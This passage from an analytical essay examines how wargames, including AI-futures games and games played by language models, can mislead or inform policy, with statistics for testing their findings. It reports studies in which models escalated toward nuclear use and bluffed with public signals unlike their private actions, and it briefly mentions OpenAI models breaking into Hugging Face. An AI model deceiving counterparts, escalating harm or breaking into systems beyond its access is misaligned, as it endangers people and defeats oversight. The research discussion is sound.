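Perla and McGrady acknowledge that a game can also make a mistake persuasive. Their example is Dark Winter, a two-day smallpox game held in June 2001. Former senator Sam Nunn played the President, alongside former governors and leading figures in public health and security. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 27 if each person infects three others.

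Perla and McGrady consider Dark Winter's assumed transmission rate far too high. It left the players with almost no means of stopping the epidemic. Nunn later told Congress that he had "determined from our wargame" that public health was now a national security issue and that the country was unprepared. He may well have been right, but the desperation he described depended heavily on the assumed rate. Designers of other exercises then applied some of Dark Winter's assumptions to different biological agents.

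Perla and McGrady suggest that the designers could have caused similar stress with only one or two cases, leaving the players to imagine what might follow. This would have removed the misleading number, but players would still have left frightened, and fear is a poor guide to how likely an attack is.

They also want games to focus more on the consequences of events than on their probabilities, because people dismiss unlikely disasters too easily. This helps someone who ignores a 1% risk altogether, but it doesn't help a government divide its budget. Two equally harrowing games could depict disasters that would do the same damage, one with a 1% chance and the other with a 0.01% chance. Players might want to spend as much on preventing the second as the first, although the first is 100 times as likely.

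The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that imagining futures in detail can distort even experts' judgement. In experiments he reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), people judged the chances of different futures for Canada and Japan and worked through scenarios of how each might come about. They came to see so many of the futures as likely that their probabilities added up to more than 100%, though only one could happen. The exercise did not make their forecasts more accurate. It most affected the flexible thinkers Tetlock called "foxes", who were normally the better forecasters.

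An invented example shows how this could happen with AI. An official gives a treaty a 30% chance, an arms race 50% and a stall in AI progress 20%. After reading a persuasive story about each, the official raises the estimates to 45%, 65% and 30%, which add up to 140%. Each new estimate might look reasonable on its own. Asking the official to make them add up to 100% would expose the problem, but wouldn't show which estimate was wrong.

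In Tetlock's experiments, people thought through scenarios but did not role-play them. If Perla and McGrady are right that games affect people more deeply than stories do, games could distort judgement more than scenarios do. A single run also follows only one path, so players might come to see that future as much more likely and neglect the others.

### Games with a message

Many organisers of AI games want players to worry more about AI. One of Intelligence Rising's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. CSER says the game is meant to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to government and corporate policy teams and to students. A well-designed game could have this effect whether or not the risks were plausible.

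Gruetzemacher told Axios he would like members of the Trump administration to play, because it would help them realise that AI development needs some coordination. He may be right about coordination, but he had already decided what they should learn from playing.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who organise Intelligence Rising, describe it as primarily a teaching tool and acknowledge that their overlapping roles may introduce bias. They would like teams elsewhere in the world to develop AI games so that everyone can compare lessons. Conviction seems more likely than money to have biased them, since roughly half the games were unpaid and facilitators often waived their fixed fee for the rest.

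The best defence of these games is that people underestimate AI, so a game that alarms them may correct a mistake. Events have supported this on the speed of AI progress, where the game's timetable proved more accurate than its designers' forecasts. But a game that is right about speed may still be wrong about whether a losing country would start a war.

Organisers who want to persuade people can still teach them something useful, as long as nobody mistakes the persuasion for evidence. If a ministry holds a workshop to alert its staff to AI risk, it should not cite the staff's alarm as evidence about that risk.

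### Who plays, and what they do afterwards

AI games have spread from researchers to companies, insurers and senior officials. In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) exercise took participants through AI-driven crises. It was held at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington that brought together people from government, industry, universities and think tanks.

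AI companies are also running their own exercises. Curi reports that their executives are preparing for an attack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi in October 2026 that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said it uses the scenarios in its exercises to prepare for a variety of circumstances and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

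The companies' planners assumed that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move quickly to shut AI down after a catastrophe. Their planning focuses on educating members of Congress. Executives think regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after a disaster. Curi describes this political strategy but does not identify any safeguard, budget or release plan that a company changed because of an exercise.

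An organisation that writes its own exercise may also leave out its own failings. Perla and McGrady call this the "sanitary fantasy", in which nothing goes wrong and nobody misbehaves on the designers' side. Their example is a game about the Iraq war that includes insurgents and alliances but nothing like the American abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. An AI company could make the same mistake if it rehearsed for criminals misusing its model but never for finding out that its own managers had ignored a warning.

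In 1998 a game preceded a request for public money. President Clinton had read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about biological terrorism, and was so alarmed that he asked intelligence experts to assess its credibility. In March the White House ran a game on the same threat. Clinton called a special cabinet meeting on 10 April and afterwards asked Congress to add $294 million to the counterterrorism budget.

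Perla and McGrady take this account from a book by Tom Mangold and Jeff Goldberg, and they think the game reinforced the novel's effect. Clinton might have asked for the money without the game, and perhaps without the novel, since officials had already warned him about biological weapons. He responded sensibly to a frightening story by asking for an expert assessment, and players of an AI game could do the same.

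Similar cases are hard to find for AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe what players came to believe rather than what their organisations did next. Showing that a game changed a government's plan would require the earlier plan, the revised one and a record from the time connecting the revision to the game. Agencies may keep such records secret, so the lack of public examples doesn't show that the games have no effect.

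The effect is probably limited, though. Contact Energy's executives ignored their role-play's findings about competitors, and the American government bombed North Vietnam despite the warnings from its games. Even players who take a lesson seriously return to colleagues who didn't play. If 12 officials play and a third of the staff leave each year, only about five will still be there after two years. Their successors will benefit only if the players wrote what they learned into a plan.

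## Can language models take the place of human players?

Intelligence Rising's facilitators took almost four years to run 43 games, each with different players. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are always available. A program can have them play one game thousands of times and change a single detail between runs, such as whether intelligence agencies blame China or a rogue AI for an attack. League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that even a well-funded organiser could not run enough human games to separate the effects of players, facilitators and rules.

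Military institutions are already experimenting with AI in wargames. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, October 2026) lists the US Naval War College's first conference on the subject and a Marine Corps tournament between humans and AI. Games played by language models are cheap to run, but they are a poor substitute for human games if the models don't behave like the people they replace.

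### Building a game without people

Snow Globe is a wargaming system from In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced it as a system in which AI, people or both can handle each stage of a game.

The organisers first write a role prompt, which tells a model who it is playing and what that character is like. In *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) based some characters on past foreign leaders, using public accounts of their politics and leadership style from sites such as Wikipedia.

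A language model doesn't retain earlier turns of the game by itself, so the program has to include them in each new prompt. This lets the designer control what each player knows, for example by leaving out a rival's secret orders.

The model then writes its move. In Snow Globe it can propose any action, as a person could in a free-form game. Other designers give the model a list of permitted actions, which makes its choices easier to count.

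Finally, a set of rules or another model adjudicates. Snow Globe uses a model that reads everyone's moves, describes the result, and can invent injects (new events introduced during play) in response. In a game about AI, one language model could play three roles. As the US President, it might propose a treaty; as China's leader, it might sign the treaty while keeping a secret laboratory; and as adjudicator, it would decide whether American spies find the laboratory.

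The adjudicator therefore has as much power as a human facilitator. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes adjudicators as dominant players rather than impartial judges, and warns that a bad game can look valid and mislead the person who relies on it.

The choice of model also matters. Brennan and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, a small model that can run on modest hardware, often drifted towards diplomacy even when this didn't suit its character. The larger GPT-3.5 did so less. A model assigned the role of an aggressive general may therefore play it too diplomatically.

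### The first studies found escalation

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now several generations old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base. Eight fictional nations, loosely based on real ones, interacted for 14 turns, each representing one day. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations. Each turn, every nation could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list that ran from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Fixed rules changed quantities such as military capacity, and GPT-3.5 summarized the consequences, whichever model was playing.

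Some simulations began with an invasion, some with a cyberattack and some with neither. The researchers scored each action by how much it escalated the conflict. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which partly repeated the experiment, the scores ran from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

All five models escalated, often suddenly, and most did so even when the simulation began peacefully. Arms races were common, but nuclear attacks were rare. Stanford HAI reports in a policy brief on the study that the most escalatory and unpredictable model, GPT-4-Base, was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This training may have restrained the other models, but a model without it is also worse at following instructions,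 so confusion may explain some of GPT-4-Base's behaviour.

No humans played, so the study could not show whether the models were more aggressive than people. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. They gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams drawn from 107 national security experts, and separately had language models simulate the teams' responses. According to the summary in Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models also failed to reflect differences between players, since their results did not change significantly when the players were described as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

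Lamparth and colleagues note that the US military tried replacing players with computers long before language models existed, which led to more "rational" play and more use of nuclear weapons. RAND's mathematicians had a similar experience in the 1950s.

### Newer models in a nuclear crisis

Payne, of King's College London, used three newer models in his own game: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

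Each turn, the model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted what the opponent would do, and finally chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received a description of each but no ranking. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one, to represent an accident or a disobeyed order, and only that model was told the change was unintended.

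The models bluffed and wrote detailed assessments of what their opponents believed. When threatened, they more often escalated than complied. League and Dawson cite Payne's figure that tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of games. Full strategic attacks were rare. No model chose to give way or withdraw, even when it was losing badly, though some reduced the level of violence.

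Deadlines seemed to change how the models played. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three that had a time limit. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole reversal, and three games of each kind is a very small sample.

Every game also had a winner, by knockout in 86% of games and otherwise by being ahead at the end. A player that cares only about winning has little reason to settle, as with the last-minute attacks in Intelligence Rising. Only models played, so nobody knows how often people would use nuclear weapons under these rules. Payne thinks such simulations are powerful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

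### An AI that was too reasonable

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which the National Security Institute at George Mason University had an older model, ChatGPT 4.0, play Russia against 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard, and NATO had to decide what the platform was for and how to respond.

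When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coastguard ships to block it, stopped exports of Arctic crude oil, protested to the UN Security Council and staged film footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. It also invented a legal basis for Russia's presence. These moves split the NATO players between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument. The model kept up the pressure for five turns without directly threatening to use nuclear weapons.

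The players and four outside experts on Russia found the ambiguity and deniable pressure realistic, but the experts thought the model was more logical and measured than the Kremlin. The model made no theatrical displays of force, used no private messages between leaders and never seemed to act out of humiliation. The Russia it played also had no supply problems, corruption or misleading reports from subordinates.

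Wolfe traces much of this to the instructions. The institute's prompt penalised escalation, and it emphasised Russian institutions but included little about President Putin's personality. The model also made factual errors. It offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland, and it cited a maritime safety convention as the basis for a "Scientific Safety Zone". The Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for one. Brennan and colleagues argue that a model's tendency to make things up is useful in a game, because it has to invent plausible events in a fictional world. The Arctic game shows that this tendency is a drawback when the game is meant to represent the real world.

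This was one run, and no human team played Russia for comparison. A group of Western analysts might have made Russia too reasonable as well.

### Where does the escalation come from?

League and Dawson expected AI players to escalate and were surprised when theirs didn't. In their game, two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, face a crisis over a long-disputed border. The players could write any move and set their own aims. They avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had an explicit goal, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were soon used.

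League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives cause escalation, rather than something in the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks (2026), had blamed the models' training text, which they say contains far more about threats and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson admit that a few runs of three versions can't settle the question. Payne's game differed from theirs in at least two ways, by giving players set goals and a menu of options, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

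| Study | Players | Goals and choices | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | One of five older models, playing eight nations | Written goals and a list of 27 actions | All models escalated; nuclear attacks were rare |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | Set goals and a menu of options; every game had a winner | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |
| Wolfe | ChatGPT 4.0 against 15 NATO representatives | Free moves, with a penalty for escalation | Steady pressure and no direct nuclear threats |
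| League and Dawson | AI players as Red and Blue | Free moves; a set goal for Red only in the third version | Nuclear weapons used only in the third version |

The two explanations are compatible. Models may have learned many aggressive strategies in training and may use them when prompted to win. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which has models play out a dispute over Greenland's sovereignty, found that escalation depended on which model was playing and how the prompt framed the situation. Framing it in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation.

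These studies can't show whether newer models are more or less aggressive than older ones, because the games changed along with the models. GPT-4 escalated in the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, while ChatGPT 4.0 showed restraint in the Arctic game, where the rules rewarded caution. But some tendencies may persist across one company's models. Payne saw strong parallels between his results and an earlier tournament of a simple cooperation game, in which previous Gemini models were ruthless, OpenAI's were cooperative and Claude was flexible. Newer models have since replaced the three he tested. Running the same game with a new model is the simplest way to find out how it plays, and the low cost of a run makes this practical.

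### One player, a thousand times

Running one model a thousand times with the same prompt shows the range of things that model tends to write, so the runs can't be treated as a thousand independent observations of people. The runs differ because the model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. Similarly, asking one official the same question every morning would show how much that official's answers vary, but not what the official's colleagues would say.

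Suppose a model signs an AI treaty in 900 of 1,000 runs, while real officials would sign it half the time. The runs would estimate how often the model signs to within about two percentage points, but they would overestimate how often officials sign by 40 points. The Greenland study has 108,427 records of actions, but they come from far fewer models, and all the records from one model reflect the same training.

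Using several models helps less than it seems to, because their developers train them on much of the same text in similar ways. Models are also poor at imitating the variety of human opinion. *GPS-Bench* (2026) cites research in which models playing the roles of people gave opinions that were too similar and misrepresented the groups those people stood for. It also cites a review of 35 studies that used models to simulate people, 15 of which judged their results only by whether they looked plausible.

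Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's decisions in ways that thousands of repetitions of the same prompt would not reveal. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on whether to strike a defenceless opponent. When the arguments were mixed, Claude Sonnet recommended a launch 93% of the time in English and 17% in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%, so the language of the reasoning caused much of the difference. Five other models recommended a launch in nearly every condition, regardless of language. An organiser who ran only the English version would get a consistent answer from Claude and never learn how much it depended on the language.

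Groups of people also share influences, as the mostly Western players of Intelligence Rising did. But each player brought their own career, temperament and loyalties, and could surprise the others in ways that no setting controls.

### Grudges, secrets and forgetting

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that language models will ever conduct a matrix game as a professional does. People arrive with grudges against the facilitator and preferences among the other players, they forget things, and even experts know less than a model can draw on. Cohen thinks these quirks make games more like real conflicts, where decision-makers have them too. She also doubts that models can keep secrets or would approach a game in the right spirit, and points to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

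Designers can imitate some of this. Payne made his model players' memories of old moves fade but kept major betrayals vivid, which gave the players something like a grudge. A program can also keep a secret from a model player by never including it in the prompt. But designers have to know what people forget and resent before they can write rules for it, and Cohen points out that these patterns are unclear. A human player's grudge can affect a run even if no one anticipated it.

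Her other objection, which is harder to answer, is that professional designers often care less about who wins than about how the players got there. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games with only AI players as wargames, because a wargame is a way to study human thinking. If a cabinet would misread a warning because two ministers dislike each other, a game without those ministers is unlikely to reveal it. A game with only AI players also gives officials no practice.

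### Should such a game inform policy?

Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argue that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and "auditable" means that outsiders can check it. The danger in an open-ended game is that a model's text can determine both what a player attempts and what then becomes true in the game. Their objection does not assume that models are poor strategists, since *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that models' strategic abilities were advancing rapidly.

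They name five failure modes. *Decision laundering* seems to mean presenting a choice as the finding of an impartial simulation when it came from the prompt or from officials who had already decided. *Adjudication opacity* means nobody can tell why the adjudicator ruled as it did. *Role collapse* occurs when a model stops behaving like its character, as Mistral 7B did when it turned to diplomacy. In *escalation-through-adjudication*, the adjudicator makes a conflict worse by how it describes events, for instance by describing a routine naval patrol as a provocation. *Failure of strategic imagination* means the models miss moves a real opponent might think of.

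Human games can fail in most of these ways too. The Japanese navy rigged its games before Midway, and Intelligence Rising's facilitators made many rulings that nobody recorded. A model at least leaves a complete transcript, though this doesn't always explain its decisions. When Wolfe's team asked ChatGPT for its reasons every turn, it mostly described what each move achieved. If a biased model adjudicates a thousand runs, its bias affects all of them, whereas a biased human facilitator affects one run at a time.

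Defenders of AI in wargaming can accept much of this and still see uses for the models. RAND analysts writing in Defense One (2025) consider AI fairly sound for familiar subjects, where people can cross-check the results. They see the greatest danger in building a new system to explore a poorly understood problem. A fully automated game about superintelligence would fall into this second category.

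Using language models to assist people is less risky than using them to replace players, because someone can reject a bad suggestion. War Room (2026) reports that the US Army War College uses language models to write detailed scenarios for its students. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* says that building a game is expensive and that the opening story often steers players towards war. A model could draft 20 different openings in minutes, and the organisers could choose among them.

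In April 2025, six people played a Snow Globe game with AI assistants that ran on GPT-4o. They could choose an assistant with a particular outlook, such as a pacifist or an aggressor. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey, probably three people out of four, said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Even with so few responses, this is encouraging, because Schelling thought a person could not produce unfamiliar ideas alone.

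Models can also stress-test a game before people spend time playing it. A designer could have models play Intelligence Rising a few hundred times to see whether one strategy always wins or whether a victory condition makes the trailing team attack. If the attacks stop when second place is worth something, they were probably an artefact of the game's design.

A search for unusual paths doesn't need independent runs either. If one run in a thousand reveals a loophole in a treaty, a lawyer can check it regardless of how the model found it. But someone has to notice the loophole first. Payne's 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, so a thousand games would produce about 37 million. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take one person more than a year of full-time work. In practice, another model would have to summarise the runs, and it might omit the unusual one.

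Matlin and Riedl think open-ended wargames should be used today to test AI agents that could influence real decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts the code from Rivera and colleagues to measure the legal and moral risks in models' choice of targets. League and Dawson also want AI in wargames because governments are increasingly likely to use it in real crises. These tests study the model itself rather than using it in place of a person, so it doesn't matter that the model lacks human quirks.

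In games about the future of AI, the obvious role for a language model is that of an AI system. A person in that role has to guess how such a system would behave, whereas a language model is at least an early example of one. Its play would not show how a superintelligence would act, but organisers could give human officials a model as an adviser and see whether they notice when its advice changes with the wording of the question.

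## How should a game's findings be tested before anyone relies on them?

After a game, whether people or language models played it, someone usually claims to have learned something from it. In quite a few runs of Intelligence Rising, for example, the bloc about to lose the AI race attacked the one about to win. An official could draw at least four conclusions from this, and each needs different evidence.

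| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| This could happen | A government losing an AI race could attack the leader | One run, plus a check outside the game that the move is possible and that someone would have a reason to make it |
| This tends to follow from that | A losing government is less likely to attack if it has a guarantee of surviving its rival's victory | Runs with and without the guarantee that are otherwise alike |
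| This is how often it happens | A third of close AI races lead to an attack | Many independent runs, with players and conditions like the real ones |
| This will happen | China will attack an American data centre by 2030 | A record of successful forecasts from similar games |

Even the first claim needs checking, because a run shows only that a player tried something and the facilitator let it work. Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, suggested in War on the Rocks that analysts compare a surprising move with the country's military doctrine and past behaviour, or ask a wider group of experts about it. The attack on a leading rival has some precedent. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor because it feared that Iraq would build nuclear weapons. This makes a similar attack on an AI project more believable, but it doesn't show how often governments that are falling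 behind would choose one.

### The purpose of the game

Bartels distinguished four types of policy game in 2020, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. Each type calls for a different test.

System exploration games draw out experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop. RAND's Day After AGI exercises mostly fit this description. Organisers can test the result by checking whether a new group of experts describes the problem in the same way. If each new group adds an important factor, the account is still incomplete.

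Alternative conditions games compare the decisions people make in different circumstances. The AI Futures Project's two runs, one with an American-led pause and one with a Chinese-led pause, are a small example. Such games support causal claims only if the runs are otherwise alike, and those two weren't.

Innovation games are meant to produce new options. One good idea can justify the game, and it doesn't matter how unusual the players were if the idea survives later testing. An office that needs a new technology can use a game to find candidates and then model the most promising ones. In an article on military education, Bartels adds that innovation comes from running a game many times with different scenarios, roles and rules, and doing research between runs. The US Naval War College did this for two decades between the world wars.

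In an evaluation game, judges compare players' actions with a standard. A government might run such a game to see whether officials follow its plan for a rogue AI. The organisers should write down the standard before play, and the judges should not know how the run ended. Otherwise, they may approve of a reckless decision because lucky dice rolls led to a good outcome.

Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of these types. Tecott (2022) points out in *Article Review 157* that a designer who wants players to leave more worried about nuclear escalation may make different choices from a researcher who wants to study it. Anyone who uses a teaching game's results as research therefore needs to know which rules the designers chose to teach the lesson.

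The sponsor's question also limits what a game can deliver. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones tend to produce specific hypotheses. Those hypotheses still need to be tested before anyone relies on them.

### What a few runs can show

All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to work with China once they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack. Four groups are too few to rule out that a large share of other groups would respond differently.

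Suppose a share *p* of all similar groups would refuse to work with China. The chance that *n* independent groups all agree is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For four groups, the bound is 53%. Even if half of all similar groups would refuse, four groups would all agree about 6% of the time.

Running a game many times helps test its findings. In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern. If the games were independent, the upper bound on the share of games with such a delay would be 7%.

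But only three facilitators led those games, and games with the same facilitator probably resemble one another. Statisticians describe this resemblance with a correlation that is 0 if such games are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always have the same result. Nobody has measured it for Intelligence Rising. Suppose it is 0.2 and each facilitator led a third of the games, or about 14.3. The 43 games then carry as much information as about 12 independent ones (43 / (1 + 13.3 × 0.2)), and the upper bound on the share of games that include a delay rises from 7% to 23%.

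More games with the same three facilitators would add little, because with a correlation of 0.2 the total could never count as more than 3 / 0.2 = 15 independent games. If ten facilitators had shared the original 43 games, they would have counted as about 26 independent ones, and the bound would have been 11%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that their team has been adding facilitators since 2023 and that existing facilitators recruit the new ones through their professional networks. The newcomers may therefore share many of the same assumptions.

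These bounds, like any rate taken from a game, apply only to similar players under the same rules. Green's experiments are some evidence that students can stand in for real decision-makers, but only in short, accurately described conflicts.

Smith and colleagues say RAND will look for trends once it has a "sufficiently large number of runs" of a scenario, so that it can judge which policies are best. RAND would need 59 independent runs without a given outcome to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the outcome occurs in at most 5% of runs. Those runs would show how consistently groups recommend a policy, but not whether it works.

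### Changing what should not matter

If a finding is about the world, it should survive changes to rules that don't represent anything in the world. Organisers can test this by changing those rules. For example, players who coordinate in Intelligence Rising get better endings partly because fewer teams have to roll for safety. If the advantage disappeared when everyone shared one roll, that would show the separate rolls were producing it. Bartels describes how RAND compared its games about a Russian invasion of the Baltic states across different players and conditions.

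Organisers need to plan any changes to a scenario from one run to the next. RAND altered the Robot Insurgency scenario slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion, which is sensible when the aim is to collect ideas. But each new version also had new players, so nobody can tell whether a difference between runs came from the scenario or the players.

Some rules rest on guesses about things nobody knows, such as how fast AI will improve. Tecott recommends that adjudicators learn from campaign analysis, a way of modelling military operations in which analysts set upper and lower limits for uncertain quantities. An AI game could do the same by having some groups play with fast progress and others with slow progress. If the trailing bloc attacks in both cases, the finding doesn't depend on the designers' forecast of AI progress.

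The facilitator's rulings need a similar check. Tecott notes that adjudicators often work under time pressure and out of sight, and that some push a game towards the result they want. An easy test is to give the written moves to a second facilitator, who rules on them without knowing the first one's decisions. If the two agree on 80% of rulings and a finding depends on three rulings in a row, they would agree on all three only about 51% of the time (0.8^3). Organisers could then rerun the game from the first ruling on which the facilitators differed.

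New kinds of players also test a finding better than more players of the same kind. If retired Chinese officials and American engineers both broke treaties at the end of a game, the result would be more convincing than ten more runs with Western AI researchers. Organisers should choose the groups before they know the results, because otherwise they may keep recruiting until one group behaves as they expected.

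All of these comparisons require a log, which should include the players' public and secret moves, their messages, and the facilitator's rulings with the reason for each. Intelligence Rising has forms for fewer than half of its games, and a form completed from memory leaves out whatever the facilitator has forgotten. The Hoover Institution is building an open archive of wargames and their data so that researchers can look for patterns across many games. Old records can also mislead, because governments may declassify some games and not others.

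Before the first run, organisers should write down what they expect and what result would change their minds. Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum warn in Lawfare that a sponsor may steer a game towards results that justify a programme it already wants. Sealing these predictions and keeping a public log make such steering harder to hide.

### Turning a game into an experiment

Checks like these can show that a finding is fragile, but researchers need a controlled comparison to find out what causes it. Groups that agree to an early pause in Intelligence Rising often have better endings, but they may have been more careful to begin with. If a coin toss decided which groups started with a pause already in force, careful and careless groups would be about equally likely to get one. With enough runs, a difference in the endings would then be due to the pause.

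*Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) is a guide to using wargames in political science research and doesn't report an experiment of its own. It defines a wargame as a game with human players, a scenario that immerses them, rules, and outcomes with consequences; the scenario need not involve war. The researcher sets the rules, writes the scenario, selects the players, and collects and analyses the data. To test whether a factor causes an outcome, the researcher runs "treatment" games that include the factor and "control" games that don't.

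They argue that games have higher ecological validity than surveys, meaning that people's behaviour in a game more closely resembles their behaviour in real life. Players are more immersed than survey respondents, may be real officials, interact with each other, and face the consequences of their decisions. Tecott adds that games could be more realistic than surveys and still not realistic enough.

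The largest experiment of this kind used an online game called SIGNAL, the Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands. Its designers wanted to know whether smaller, more specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. Some strategists think such weapons strengthen deterrence, while others think leaders would find them too easy to use. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) sets out five requirements for the experiment. Researchers must assign players to conditions at random, be able to repeat the game, change one thing at a time, record what players do and avoid nudging them towards a particular result.

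Three players, called Green, Purple and Orange, compete for five rounds on a map of hexagons. They score points by building towns and bases, gathering resources and losing as little territory as possible. In each round they place tokens to signal where they might act, sometimes as a bluff, and then choose which of their prepared actions to carry out. They can also make and break alliances. Fixed rules determine the results, so there is no facilitator to influence them. The designers invented the countries to discourage players from imitating real ones.

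Orange has no nuclear weapons. In the control games, Green and Purple have large ones that each destroy six hexagons. In the treatment games, they also have small ones that destroy a single hexagon and others that disable a hexagon's infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analyses 209 control games and 216 treatment games in which players had additional weapons. The odds of nuclear use were only 2% higher in the treatment games, a difference easily explained by chance. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about a third lower to about 57% higher, so even 425 games are too few to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

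The players knew which round was the last, and that nobody could retaliate after it. When that round is excluded, the additional weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 24%, though this could still be due to chance. The estimates also imply that in about one control game in eight, players used nuclear weapons only in the last round. Intelligence Rising's facilitators remember something similar happening to treaties, but SIGNAL's automatic log makes it possible to count how often players waited until the last round to use nuclear weapons.

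Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people, who advised a leader about a rival's planned military base, a cyberattack by an unknown party and a nuclear threat. According to the paper's regression table, about 33% of those with only large nuclear weapons recommended using one, compared with 64% of those who also had the specialised weapons, a statistically significant difference.

A researcher who had run only the survey would have concluded that the additional weapons are dangerous, but the game showed no clear effect. Researchers can't check either result against a real nuclear war. Part of the survey result may come from its design. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with the additional weapons had three nuclear options instead of one. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's top recommendation, the difference was no longer significant.

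The paper also analyzes nuclear use by 850 individual players, but this probably adds no information to the analysis of the 425 games. The estimated effect is identical, and the margin of error is smaller by a factor of exactly √2, which is the pattern that entering every game's result twice would produce. Reddie and Goldblum published their data, so anyone can check. In another analysis, women were less likely than men to use nuclear weapons first. That difference may be real, but the analysis covered six personal characteristics. If none of them mattered, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level.

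SIGNAL also shows why a claim about causes differs from one about frequency. Its players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games, while no government has used one in war since 1945, so the 73% is not a sound estimate of anything outside the game. Comparing the two versions could still be informative, provided that whatever makes players so ready to use nuclear weapons doesn't also change how they respond to the smaller ones. That is a strong assumption about players who joined from a university laboratory or from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

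An AI game could use the same design to test RAND's suggestion that fast attribution matters. Half the groups, chosen at random, would learn within an hour who attacked, and the rest would not. If this raised the share of groups that recommend working with China from 50% to 70%, RAND would need about 186 groups, 93 in each half, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RAND has already run its exercises hundreds of times, so this is feasible if it uses one scenario and keeps everything else the same. Running that many groups through Intelligence Rising at its 2020–2024 pace would take about 17 years. Language models could finish the runs in a day, but the result would describe how language models respond to fast attribution rather than how people do.

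Randomising individuals would require fewer runs, because each run would supply a dozen answers. Before the discussion, half the people at the table could receive a report that blames China and the other half a report that blames a rogue AI, and each person could write down a recommendation. But because people would answer before playing through the discussion, this would be a survey rather than a test of the game, and in the SIGNAL project the survey and the game produced different results.

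### Scoring foresight

To find out whether a game helps people predict real events, organisers have to turn its findings into questions with definite answers. A game in which teams steal AI secrets, for example, could lead to this question: "Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will the US government publicly accuse another government of stealing the weights of an American company's AI model?" The question specifies the event, the dates and who decides whether it happened.

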